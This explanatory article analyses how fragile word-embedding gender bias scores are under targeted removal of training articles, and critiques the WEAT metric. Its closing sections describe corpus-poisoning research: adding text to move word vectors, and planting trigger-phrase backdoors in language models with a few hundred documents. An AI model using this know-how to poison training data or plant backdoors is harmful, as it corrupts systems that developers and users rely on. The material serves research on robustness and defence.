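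Larger removals had larger effects. In slides for a talk on the paper, Brunet and colleagues report that removing the 10,000 articles that raised the score most (0.7% of all articles) took it from 1.14 to −1.27. The arts words then leaned male more strongly than the science words had at the start. Removing the 10,000 articles that lowered the score most raised it only to 1.7.

Much of the difference between the fall of 2.41 and the rise of 0.56 comes from the score's limits of −1.94 and 1.94. The rise covered about 70% of the distance to the upper limit, and the fall covered about 78% of the distance to the lower limit.

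The predictions and the retrained scores agreed closely. Across the ten targeted sets for each combination of corpus and test, the squared correlation (r²) between the average predicted score and the average retrained score was:

| | Science and arts | Instruments and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0.986 | 0.993 |

An r² of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. These values are impressive, but each comes from only ten points, and the points aren't independent because the sets are nested. Half of the sets should raise the score and half should lower it, which spreads the points over a wider range and makes a high correlation easier to get.

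Predictions can also be consistently too small despite a high r². When removing a set reversed the sign of the score, the estimates ranked the sets correctly but understated how much the score changed after retraining. This may be partly because the influence function leaves out the change in the Hessian.

### Removing articles at random

Removing random sets of 1,000 articles did not reverse the score, so the reversal depends on which articles are removed. Brunet and colleagues compared the scores after each removal with the original scores using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread within each group would explain.

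| Type of set | Sets tested | Sets with a significant change (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 40 | 38 |
| Random | 36 | 2 |

At a 5% threshold, about two of 36 comparisons should look significant even if random removals have no effect. The two random sets that produced a significant change both came from Wikipedia, and they changed only the instruments and weapons score. The two targeted sets that produced no significant change had just ten articles each.

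The six random New York Times sets were ten times as large as the set that reversed the score, yet removing them didn't change it significantly. The reversal therefore can't be a result of losing text in general. With ten original runs, five retrainings per set and a standard deviation of 0.124, the t-test would miss a shift smaller than about 0.15 more than half the time, but bringing the score down to zero would take a shift of 1.14.

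Removing random articles has little effect on the bias score because the vast majority have almost no estimated effect on it, and the rest include some that raise it and some that lower it. Each targeted set contains only articles that push the score in one direction.

### Would simple counting find the same articles?

The influence estimates take some work to derive, so it is reasonable to ask whether an easier method would do. Brunet and colleagues tried one that skips GloVe when it ranks the articles. It uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

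$$\text{PPMI}_{ij} = \max\left(\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},\ 0\right)$$

P(i,j) is the share of all co-occurrences that involve words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are each word's overall share. A pair that appears together four times as often as expected gets log 4, or about 1.39. A pair that appears together less often than expected gets zero.

Each word's row of PPMI values is a very long vector, so WEAT can run on these rows without any training. Across 2,000 randomly generated word sets from the New York Times corpus, the PPMI scores and the GloVe scores had an r² of 0.725. Recomputing the PPMI score without a given article is also fast. Brunet and colleagues could therefore rank every article by its effect on the PPMI score, remove the top ones, retrain GloVe and measure how much the GloVe score changed.

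The table gives their results for the science and arts score on Wikipedia. The percentages show how much the GloVe score changed after retraining, and the numbers in brackets are the resulting scores, calculated from the original average of 0.957.

| Articles removed | Share of corpus | Chosen by PPMI | Chosen by influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 score-raising | 0.03% | −4% (0.92) | −40% (0.57) |
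| 30 score-raising | 0.10% | −23% (0.74) | −57% (0.41) |
| 100 score-raising | 0.34% | −50% (0.48) | −147% (−0.45) |
| 300 score-raising | 1.02% | −67% (0.32) | −187% (−0.83) |
| 10 score-lowering | 0.03% | −0.5% (0.95) | +32% (1.26) |
| 30 score-lowering | 0.10% | +20% (1.15) | +53% (1.46) |
| 100 score-lowering | 0.34% | +15% (1.10) | +79% (1.71) |
| 300 score-lowering | 1.02% | +47% (1.41) | +84% (1.76) |

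A fall of more than 100% means the score has changed sign. Removing 100 articles chosen by the influence estimate changed the sign, but removing 300 chosen by PPMI did not. Removing the 300 PPMI articles lowered the score only slightly more than removing the best 30 did.

One standard deviation of the original score is about 16% of its average, so the smallest changes in the PPMI column could easily be chance. That may also be why 100 score-lowering articles chosen by PPMI seem to have less effect than 30. (The paper is inconsistent about how many runs these averages include. The caption to this comparison has ten retrained embeddings, and the general description of the method has five per set.)

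The comparison somewhat favours the influence estimate, because its ranking was built to predict changes in GloVe and the PPMI ranking was built for a different representation of the same text. But the analyst wants to explain the GloVe score, and PPMI missed most of the articles that mattered to that score.

The Wikipedia result also shows that a larger corpus doesn't necessarily make a bias score more robust. The New York Times corpus has 48 times as many articles as the Wikipedia one, but reversing its score took at most ten times as many removals, or about a fifth as large a share of the corpus. The two setups differ in vector size and kind of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of corpus size.

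### Effects beyond GloVe and WEAT

The articles were chosen for their effect on GloVe, and the same removals might do nothing to an embedding from another algorithm. To find out, Brunet and colleagues trained five word2vec embeddings for each New York Times removal set, using the continuous bag-of-words version with the same vocabulary, vector size and window. The talk slides give the science and arts scores for the largest sets:

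| Articles removed | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 score-raising | −1.27 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 score-lowering | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The word2vec score moved in the same direction, but only about half as far. Removing 0.7% of the articles left it close to zero, without reversing it. A reversal from removing 1,000 articles (0.07%) was therefore shown only for GloVe. The word2vec experiment doesn't show that the score is harder to change in that model, because a ranking made for word2vec might identify articles with a stronger effect on it.

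Some transfer between GloVe and word2vec is unsurprising, since they are trained on the same text and often give similar scores. Over 2,000 random word sets, their scores had an r² of 0.803. The PPMI score, which involves no training, also changed clearly when the selected articles were removed.

Brunet and colleagues then replaced the bias score with a measure that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It uses a set of gendered words to define a line through the vector space from female to male, and each word's position along this line is its gender association. Brunet's team built the line from the male and female lists in WEAT and placed the sixteen science and arts words on it, before and after removing the 10,000 articles at each end of the ranking. The words shifted strongly in the expected directions.

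This second measure uses the same 32 words, so it isn't an independent test of gender bias. But unlike WEAT, it doesn't divide by the spread of the associations. The word vectors themselves had moved, so WEAT's denominator can't be the only cause of the reversal.

Analogy accuracy did not noticeably change in either the GloVe or the word2vec embeddings. An analyst who ran only this usual quality check would see no sign that the articles were missing. The analogy questions cover a much wider vocabulary than the bias test does, and nearly all of the text remained.

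### How much the top articles contribute

Brunet and colleagues list the 50 articles with the largest estimated effects on the New York Times science and arts score, 25 from each end of the ranking. These are the top five on each side:

| Score-raising article | Value | Score-lowering article | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory | 0.38 | Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some | −0.52 |
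| Gunman in Iowa Wrote of Plans in Five Letters | 0.32 | For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky | −0.50 |
| Engineer Warned About Dire Impact of Liftoff Damage | 0.29 | Sorting Through the Confusion Over Estrogen | −0.49 |
| Fred Gillett, 64; Studied Infrared Astronomy | 0.29 | Young Astronomers Scan Night Sky and Help Wanted Ads | −0.36 |
| Robert Harrington, 50, Astronomer in Capital | 0.27 | Campus Where Stars Are a Major | −0.33 |

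The list doesn't give units, but its values are percentages of the average original score, as on the paper's histograms. The obituary listed at 0.38 therefore accounts for 0.38% of the total score of 1.14, not a third of it. The values can't be score points, because the 25 score-raising values sum to 5.78 and the score's whole range is only 3.9.

Read as percentages, the contributions of the top 25 score-raising articles add up to 5.78% of the bias score of 1.14, or about 0.07. That is roughly half the standard deviation between training runs, so the effect of removing all 25 would be hard to notice. The obituary of Strand contributes about 0.004. Detecting an effect that small in four attempts out of five would take around 13,000 training runs with the article and another 13,000 without it.

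The reversal took hundreds of articles because each one has only a small effect on the score. The 25th score-raising article has a value of 0.18%, and every later one has at most that. Even if every later article matched it, the values would add up to 100% only after more than 500 articles. A thousand articles need to average only a little over 0.1% each to bring the score below zero.

### What the articles are about

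Most of the 50 articles make sense as influences on gender associations. Those that raise the score are mainly about the work of male engineers and scientists. They include five obituaries of men who studied or wrote about the stars, and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. Among the articles that lower the score, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" is about the gap in pay and recognition between male and female astronomers, and many others include interviews with female doctors or scientists.

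The astronomy article also shows why "bias decreasing" is a misleading description of an article's content. An article about discrimination against women in science lowers the score because it places words for women near words for science. Removing it would raise the score, so an editor who deleted articles about sexism from a training corpus to reduce bias could increase the measured bias instead.

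The article about the Iowa shooting is among those that raise the score, probably because it uses "he" and "his" near "physics". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Shoots 4 to Death, Kills Self on Iowa Campus*, the gunman was a graduate student in physics who shot four people in the building that housed the physics department. Co-occurrence counts don't reflect whether an article praises or condemns a man, so a report of a murder can raise the score just as an admiring obituary does.

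A few articles have estimated effects that seem to contradict their content. "The Guide", a listing of Long Island events, mentions an astronomy event hosted by a group named Woman in Science, which should bring science closer to the female words. Yet its estimated value is 0.25, which places it among the articles that raise the score. Brunet and colleagues don't explain this case. They found only two or three of the 50 articles entirely unrelated to gender, science or the arts.

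Other influential articles contain some of the male or female words but none of the sixteen science and arts words, only synonyms for them. These articles can still change the score because they change the vectors of the gender words. If an article often uses "she" near "telescope", for example, the vector for "she" moves closer to those of other words that appear near "telescope", including "astronomy". A search for articles in which "she" and "astronomy" appear close together would miss that article.

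In an earlier version of the paper, Brunet and colleagues suggested that the method could support a "bias-checker" for newspapers, which would classify a submitted article as more or less biased than the newspaper's average. The experiments give limited support for that use, because they show that the estimates work for groups of articles, but no retraining confirmed the estimate for a single article. The case of "The Guide" suggests that the checker could also flag a notice about a women's science event as biased. In the same version, Brunet and colleagues also suggested comparing whole sections of a newspaper or the work of different authors, which is closer to what the experiments tested if each group is a small part of the corpus.

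The 50 articles also cover a surprisingly narrow range of subjects. Thirteen of the titles include "astronomy", "astronomer" or "astronomers", although "astronomy" is only one of the eight science words. A report on two firms buying the department store Neiman Marcus is among the score-lowering articles, probably because the store is known for its "his and hers" gifts. "Astronomy" and "hers" are each the rarest word on their list.

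## Why rare words let a few documents decide the score

GloVe fits a word's vector to the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts, so the effect of removing an article depends on what share of each count the article supplies. In the earlier example, the count for "astronomy" and "she" fell from 10 to 6, which lowered its logarithm by 0.51. If the count had been 1,000, losing the same article would have lowered the logarithm by only 0.004. Rare words have small counts, so removing a single article can move their vectors much further.

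GloVe doesn't protect rare words by giving small counts less weight. Each word vector has its own regression, and the weights only determine how much one neighbour matters compared with another. If all the counts for "astronomy" were below 100 and became ten times smaller, the weights would all shrink by the same factor, which would cancel out. An article containing the word would then make up ten times as large a share of the counts, and removing it would move the vector roughly ten times as far.

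WEAT then averages over each list, giving rare words the same weight as common ones. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) counted the same sixteen gender words in English Wikipedia. "Her" occurred 3,720,408 times and "hers" 5,706 times, yet each makes up one eighth of the female average. The rarest male word, "boy", occurred 124,326 times, so no male word's vector is as easy to change by removing a few documents.

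### Rare words in the New York Times experiment

Brunet and colleagues checked whether rarity mattered for the test words in general because "astronomy" and "hers" were prominent in the most influential articles. Removing the articles shifted rarer words further relative to the other test words, and the size of the shift correlated strongly with the logarithm of a word's frequency (r² = 0.828). The relationship might be weaker for random removals, because the researchers chose these articles for their effect on the score, and choosing them that way favours articles containing words that move easily.

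Frequency is only part of the explanation. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that a rare word can be stable if many documents use it in the same way, and that having most occurrences in a few documents can make even a common word unstable. "Astronomy" is probably vulnerable because it is rare and tends to occur repeatedly in articles about astronomy.

Judging by their titles, four of the 25 score-lowering articles are about estrogen or hormone therapy, including the one with the largest effect. The word "hers" may explain why. *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*, by Hulley, Grady and colleagues, describes a well-known trial of these hormones called the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, or HERS. The WEAT lists contain "nasa" and "einstein" in lower case, which suggests that the embedding didn't distinguish capital letters from lower-case ones.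 The trial's abbreviation and the pronoun would then be the same word, and articles about the trial would move the vector for "hers" closer to those for scientific words. Brunet and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

*2 Equity Firms Set to Acquire Neiman Marcus* (Sorkin and Rozhon, 2005) also puts "hers" next to a technology word, in the phrase "$400,000 his-and-hers robots".

### Articles with no science or arts words

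Articles with gender words but no science or arts words can still change the score, through neighbours that the two groups of words share. GloVe fits each word vector to the context vectors of the word's neighbours, not to other word vectors. The count for "hers" and "astronomy" therefore affects how well the word vector of "hers" matches the context vector of "astronomy", but WEAT uses the cosine between the two word vectors. That cosine is high when both words have similar counts with many of the same neighbours, such as "telescope" and "observatory". "Hers" is the easiest gender word to move in this way.

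### How far one word has to move

Suppose seven science words each have an association of 0.02, an eighth, "astronomy", has 0.10, and all eight arts words have −0.01. The science average is (7 × 0.02 + 0.10)/8 = 0.03, so the gap between the two groups is 0.04. If only the association for "astronomy" changes, the gap closes when that association falls to −0.22, which lowers the science average to −0.01. Below −0.22, the score is negative.

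| Association of "astronomy" | Science average | Gap | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 1.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 1.94 |
| −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.91 |
| −0.22 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.058 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.077 | −0.13 |

The score initially rises as "astronomy" becomes less male. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, but the standard deviation it is divided by shrinks faster because "astronomy" is no longer an outlier. An analyst who saw only the score would conclude that the bias had increased.

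The standard deviation also limits how negative the score can become. When one association is very far from the other fifteen, it adds an eighth of its distance to the gap and a quarter to the standard deviation, so the score approaches −0.5. With eight words in each target list, changing a single target word's association cannot take a score from above 0.5 to below −0.5. Removing the 10,000 New York Times articles that raised the score most did take it from above 0.5 to below −0.5, so the removal must have changed the associations of more than one target word.

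A single attribute word can do this because it enters all sixteen associations. In the example, suppose the cosine of "hers" rises by 0.32 with every science word and stays the same with the arts words. Each science association falls by an eighth of that, or 0.04, so the science average falls by 0.04 and the gap closes. If the cosine rises by 0.32 with the arts words too, both averages fall by 0.04, and neither the gap nor the standard deviation changes. The change in the gap depends only on the difference between the two shifts, so a rise of 0.20 with the science words and a fall of 0.12 with the arts words also closes it.

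Closing the gap takes a shift of 0.32, eight times the gap, whether "astronomy" or "hers" moves. That is a large change for one word, and in practice several words probably share it. But the required shift depends on the size of the gap, which the score doesn't show. If every association in the example were a tenth as large, a shift of 0.032 would be enough.

### Frequency changes the associations themselves

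A word's frequency can affect its gender association even when its contexts carry no information. Valentini and colleagues calculated the gender associations of all words that occurred at least 100 times in Wikipedia. With GloVe, common words leaned male on average and rare words leaned female. The pattern remained when they trained new embeddings after randomly shuffling the corpus's words, which keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts. A WEAT score could therefore differ from zero just because the science words and the arts words differ in frequency.

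In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. The count for "she" barely changed. In the GloVe embeddings, common words tended to lean towards the more common pronoun, and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned more female than "hostess" did.

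These deletions were far larger than the removals from the New York Times, and the most extreme one eliminated more than 99.9% of the occurrences of "he". They therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing a thousand articles, but stronger evidence against comparing scores between corpora that use the test words at different rates.

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) computed a WEAT score for tweets from each of 214 American metropolitan areas, using Black and white Americans' names and pleasant and unpleasant words. The scores correlated with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, though three of the correlations were in the unexpected direction. For example, the correlation with residents' average implicit bias was 0.23. When the researchers controlled for how often Black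 names appeared relative to white names, none of the five correlations remained significant. They argue that embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words, so the score was high where few people used Black names.

### The proof that WEAT overestimates bias

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and they prove two results in support. The first concerns the frequency of the attribute words. Take a word w and a single pair of attribute words, x and y, such as "man" and "woman". The word's association is

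$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\|x\|} - \frac{w \cdot y}{\|y\|}\right)$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to words x and y if its co-occurrence statistic is the same with both. For GloVe, that statistic is the log of the co-occurrence count. If the embedding reproduces these statistics perfectly, and under some further assumptions about its geometry, the dot products w · x and w · y are equal. But WEAT uses the cosine, which also divides by the lengths of x and y, and a vector's length depends on how common the word is. If both dot products are 6, w has length 5, and x and y have lengths 6 and 5, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.24. WEAT then gives w an association of −0.04, even though w is unbiased by this definition.

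Ethayarajh and colleagues think this often goes unnoticed for gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But "he" is more than three times as common as "she" in the Wikipedia counts. In a full WEAT, this mismatch changes the gap only if it affects the science and arts words differently.

They also show that when each list has one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because the numerator is the difference between two associations and the standard deviation is half the size of that difference. (The sample standard deviation would give 1.41 or −1.41.) In one of their examples, the associations of "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001, and the effect size is still 2. An analyst can also choose the attribute words to get a preferred answer. For example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when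 they are "man" and "woman".

The proofs show that WEAT can indicate a bias where there is none, or a very large effect where the difference is tiny. This doesn't mean that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, because unequal frequencies could also hide a real association. *The SAME score* (2022) and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) also both prove that the effect size can be zero when individual words have associations.

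Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing the cosine with the dot product of a word's vector and a single gender direction, which they compute from the differences between paired words. This avoids dividing by the lengths of the attribute vectors, but a rare word's vector would still be easy to move.

### Dropping, weighting and adding words

The simplest remedy is to drop the rare words. The test would lose little without "hers", since it would still include "she" and "her". If "astronomy" were dropped too, seven science words would remain, and the rarest of them would become the easiest to move by removing articles. Brunet and colleagues report no removal experiment without these two words, so it is unclear how many more articles would have to be removed to reverse the score.

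Researchers routinely drop rare surnames from tests of ethnic bias, which Vallebueno and colleagues show can distort the result. In a corpus of twentieth-century American texts, they measured more bias against Asian surnames when they used only common surnames than when they used the full list. The most common ones tended to belong to historical figures such as Mao, who are not typical of people with Asian surnames. Vallebueno and colleagues prefer to keep the rare names and calculate an uncertainty interval that reflects how little data there is on them. That interval treats the corpus as fixed, so it doesn't cover the effect of removing documents.

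Weighting the words by frequency would keep every word but make the test mostly a comparison of pronouns. With the Wikipedia counts, "she" and "her" would get 86% of the weight on the female list, and "he" and "his" would get the same share on the male list. Weighting by the logarithm of frequency would be too mild, because "hers" would still get more than half the weight of "her".

Nobody appears to have tried a frequency-weighted WEAT, but an alternative score that Valentini, Rosati and colleagues tested weights the gender words in a similar way. It adds up a target word's co-occurrences with all the female words, does the same for the male words, and compares the two rates, so "hers" counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. This score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It misses associations that run through shared neighbours,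 and it is noisy for rare target words such as "astronomy".

Longer lists reduce the weight of each word. In a list of 25 words, a single word would have to shift by 25 times the gap to close it, compared with eight times in a list of eight. The instruments and weapons test uses lists of 25 words, but removing even 100 targeted New York Times articles changed its score significantly. Longer lists also tend to include more rare words, and the lists in this test include "bagpipe", "harpsichord" and "teargas".

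Adding words can also change what the test measures. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers and found that tests for the effect of word frequency were rare or non-existent. They also compared how close several published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. They cite earlier work in which using more word pairs brought only small improvements. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated their analysis with several minimum word frequencies and confirmed that the choice of words affects the results.

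Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to averaging the words before testing for significance. In their simulations, this procedure often indicated bias in data they had generated without any. They instead model the cosines of individual word pairs and include neutral words for comparison, which gives fairly wide intervals. An analyst who looked at the words separately could see whether "astronomy" alone had changed the average, but would lose the convenience of a single score.

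## Adding text to a corpus to move a word's vector

Brunet and colleagues could delete articles because they controlled the whole corpus. An outsider usually can't, but anyone can add text to a public source such as Wikipedia, and developers may later train on it. Adding text to make the trained model behave in a particular way is called corpus poisoning. Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied it in word embeddings when many language systems still relied on them. They found that someone who adds a small amount of text to Wikipedia can largely choose which words a given word ends up close to.

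### Appearing together and keeping similar company

Two words can be related in a corpus because they often appear together, as "blood" and "pressure" do. Researchers call this first-order co-occurrence. Words can also be related because they appear near the same other words, which is called second-order co-occurrence. For example, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" may seldom share a sentence, but both occur near words like "morning", "meeting" and "last".

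GloVe can reflect both. The original program adds each word's two vectors, w and u, to produce the finished embedding. Multiplying two of these sums gives four products:

$$(w_i + u_i)\cdot(w_j + u_j) = \underbrace{w_i\cdot u_j + u_i\cdot w_j}_{\text{appearing together}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot w_j + u_i\cdot u_j}_{\text{similar company}}$$

Training fits the first two products to the logarithm of the pair's own count, so they rise when the two words appear side by side more often. It doesn't fit the last two to any count, and they are large when the two words share many neighbours. In an embedding that keeps only the word vectors w, only the product w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub> remains, so the cosines depend mainly on shared neighbours.

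Schuster and colleagues combined the two kinds of relation in a formula that uses only co-occurrence counts to predict how close two words will be in the embedding. They then showed that changing the counts to raise the formula's value causes the words to move closer together in the trained embedding. Like the influence function, the formula can be used to plan a change without retraining for every candidate. It requires only text, which is public for Wikipedia, whereas the influence function requires the parameters of the trained embedding.

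PPMI, which also uses only counts, poorly predicted the effects of the Wikipedia removals, but that task was harder in one respect because ranking existing articles required detecting small differences between them. An attacker can write text that changes one word's counts by a large amount, so a rough prediction may be good enough.

### One hundred word pairs

The main test used the full English Wikipedia and 100 pairs of words. The aim was to make one word in each pair a close neighbour of the other. A change budget of 1,250 limited both the number of short sequences added for a pair and the number of times any one word could appear in them.

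The outcome measure was neighbour rank. If 36 words in the vocabulary are closer to a word than its partner is, the partner has rank 37.

| Algorithm | Median rank before | Median rank after |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | about 192,000 | 2 |
| word2vec (skip-gram) | about 183,000 | 37 |

The starting ranks are about as expected for unrelated words in a vocabulary of nearly 400,000. After the additions, at least half of the GloVe pairs had at most one other word ranked closer. The effect on skip-gram was weaker but still very large. It may have been weaker partly because word2vec normally outputs only one of its two sets of vectors, so placing two words side by side affects the output less directly.

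The attack still worked when the attacker planned the changes using only a tenth of the corpus. This makes sense because a random tenth of the text should keep the proportions between common counts about the same. The attack also worked when the victim trained with a different algorithm from the one the attacker had planned for. The New York Times removals also carried over from GloVe to word2vec, with about half the effect.

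Schuster and colleagues also tried letting the attacker delete text as well as add it. This barely helped in the three pairs they tested. Three pairs are too few for a reliable average, but there are good reasons to expect this result.

### Why deletion helped so little here

Adding text can directly give a word a strong tie to a chosen partner, even if the two are unrelated. Unrelated words share few contexts, and deletion cannot create more. Deleting text can weaken the word's ties to its current neighbours, but many words other than the chosen partner might then take their place.

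The earlier one-dimensional example for "astronomy" illustrates the difference. Its vector started at 0.831, and lower values are closer to "she". The table shows the vector after an exact refit for each change, with the context vectors and bias terms held constant.

| Change | New vector |
|---|---|
| None | 0.831 |
| "she" count raised from 10 to 14 | 0.745 |
| "she" count raised from 10 to 50 | 0.079 |
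| "she" count raised from 10 to 100 | −0.545 |
| "she" count raised from 10 to 1,000 | −1.859 |
| "he" count lowered from 40 to 9 | 0.498 |

Small additions and deletions move the vector about equally far. Adding 4 to the "she" count moves it by 0.085, and removing 4 moves it by 0.079 in the other direction. Large deletions, however, reach a limit. Deleting text about "he" moves the vector farthest when the "he" count reaches 9. Below that, GloVe gives the pair so little weight that the vector starts to move back. Additions have no such limit, but each further mention moves the vector less because GloVe uses the logarithm of the count.

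Deletion worked so well on the WEAT score because the score compares averages, and the corpus already contained text that pushed it in both directions. Removing the articles on one side left those on the other side to determine the sign. The words also had a much shorter distance to move. A word that starts at a typical rank for unrelated words has to pass nearly half the vocabulary to reach second place, but a WEAT score changes sign as soon as the arts average passes the science average, and the gap between them may be only a few hundredths.

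Deletion still takes more words than addition to change the score. Articles in the New York Times corpus average about 690 words, so removing a thousand whole articles removes roughly 690,000 words, most of them irrelevant to the test. An attacker who adds text, by contrast, can write every sentence to move the word's vector.

### Could an outsider reverse a bias score?

Schuster and colleagues moved the vectors of chosen words but did not measure a bias score. Their result makes it likely that adding text can reverse a score, at least when the score's word lists include rare words. Based on the Wikipedia counts from Valentini and colleagues, 1,250 more occurrences would increase the total for "hers" by 22%, but the total for "her" by only 0.03%. Moving the vector for "hers" towards the science words and away from the arts words would lower the score.

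No published study seems to have tested this with an outsider's additions and a WEAT score. Several come close.

*Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) added text to a corpus to reduce bias. The researchers made a new version of every sentence by swapping its male and female words. They then trained on the original corpus plus half of the new sentences, and on the original plus all of them. They tracked the bias scores of ten occupations, five that had leaned male and five that had leaned female, and all ten scores moved towards zero. With all the new sentences added, every score fell within the range that the paper treats as unbiased. This confirms that added text can change measured gender associations, but the method required a new version of every sentence, which only the owner of a corpus could add.

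Later work also shifted WEAT scores by removing text from a corpus. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) lowered the score by removing some of the sentences that matched a gender stereotype, and raised it by removing some that contradicted one.

Silva and colleagues used influence estimates to pick out training examples that raise or lower bias. They then trained a finished skip-gram embedding further on the examples that lower it, and reversed the effect of those that raise it by taking training steps in the opposite direction. On the biased half of their Wikipedia sentences, a score for gender and careers fell from 0.48 to 0.01, and a score for race and pleasantness fell from 0.53 to 0.02. When they swapped the two groups of examples, the bias increased. This is good evidence that a small, well-chosen set of texts can raise or lower a WEAT score. But Silva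 and colleagues controlled the embedding and had all of its training data, and an outsider would have neither advantage.

Many of the examples that lowered the scores leaned the other way rather than being neutral, for instance by putting male words near art. Two of the most influential sentences for the race score, in the neutral half of the data, defined Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia, and neither contained any of the names in the test. Silva and colleagues found that African-American names lay closer to religious terms than European-American names did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 against 0.06. Sentences that linked religion to hatred therefore made the African-American names look less pleasant. Because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, added text could change a bias score without mentioning either of the groups being compared.

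### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Recent research on corpus poisoning is mostly about large language models, which learn from far more text than GloVe did. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that text. For the largest models, even a small percentage would be more text than an attacker could realistically control.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to test whether poisoning a larger corpus takes more documents. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,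 so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest.

That is a far smaller share than the 0.07% of articles in the New York Times removal, but the two shouldn't be compared directly. A trigger phrase usually doesn't appear in ordinary text, so even a large number of clean documents provides no competing evidence about it. The words in a bias test occur throughout the corpus, so their counts grow as the corpus grows, and a fixed number of added documents changes the logarithms of those counts by less. I therefore expect the number of documents needed to move a WEAT score to rise with the size of the corpus.

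Even for language models, the number of poisoned examples needed isn't constant in every setting. Souly and colleagues found that a second behaviour, switching from English to German, slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. Both the number of poisoned examples and their share mattered in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which examined fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned examples taught one model to answer someone called Michael in German, but 400 did not. The clean examples were also necessary. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, while 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones produced them 92% of the time, although that figure comes from a single run.

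The amount of text needed also depends on the behaviour being planted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of a corpus. That was about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents, though some effect remained at 0.0005%.

A model's general quality follows the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. In theory, for a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, the parameters move by

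$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

where g is the gradient on the poisoned text minus the gradient on the clean text. This is the influence function again, with the poisoned share in place of 1/n. Training has already minimised the loss on clean text, so a small step away from the minimum raises it only in proportion to ε². Training doesn't minimise a bias score, which can therefore change in proportion to ε itself. For a small ε, that is a much larger effect. The same reasoning would explain why the New York Times removals left analogy accuracy almost unchanged. The language models that Halder and colleagues trained did not follow the ε² rule exactly, and the exponent they measured drifted with model size and training time.

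The closest parallel to moving a word's associations comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026). They considered an outsider who can only post public comments on web pages. They estimate that about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl could carry such a comment into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the modern corpus they studied.

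They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested which of the two the models preferred in new sentences. These are names that ordinary text mentions constantly, as it does the words in a bias test. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the results were:

| Poisoned share of the text | Prefers the favoured company | After instruction tuning |
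|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The first 0.001% of poisoned text had more effect than the next hundredfold increase. The smallest model moved by only 3 points at that share, but its corpus was a twentieth of the size, so it was trained on a twentieth as much poisoned text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, removed most of the shift. A word embedding has no such second stage unless someone deliberately debiases it.

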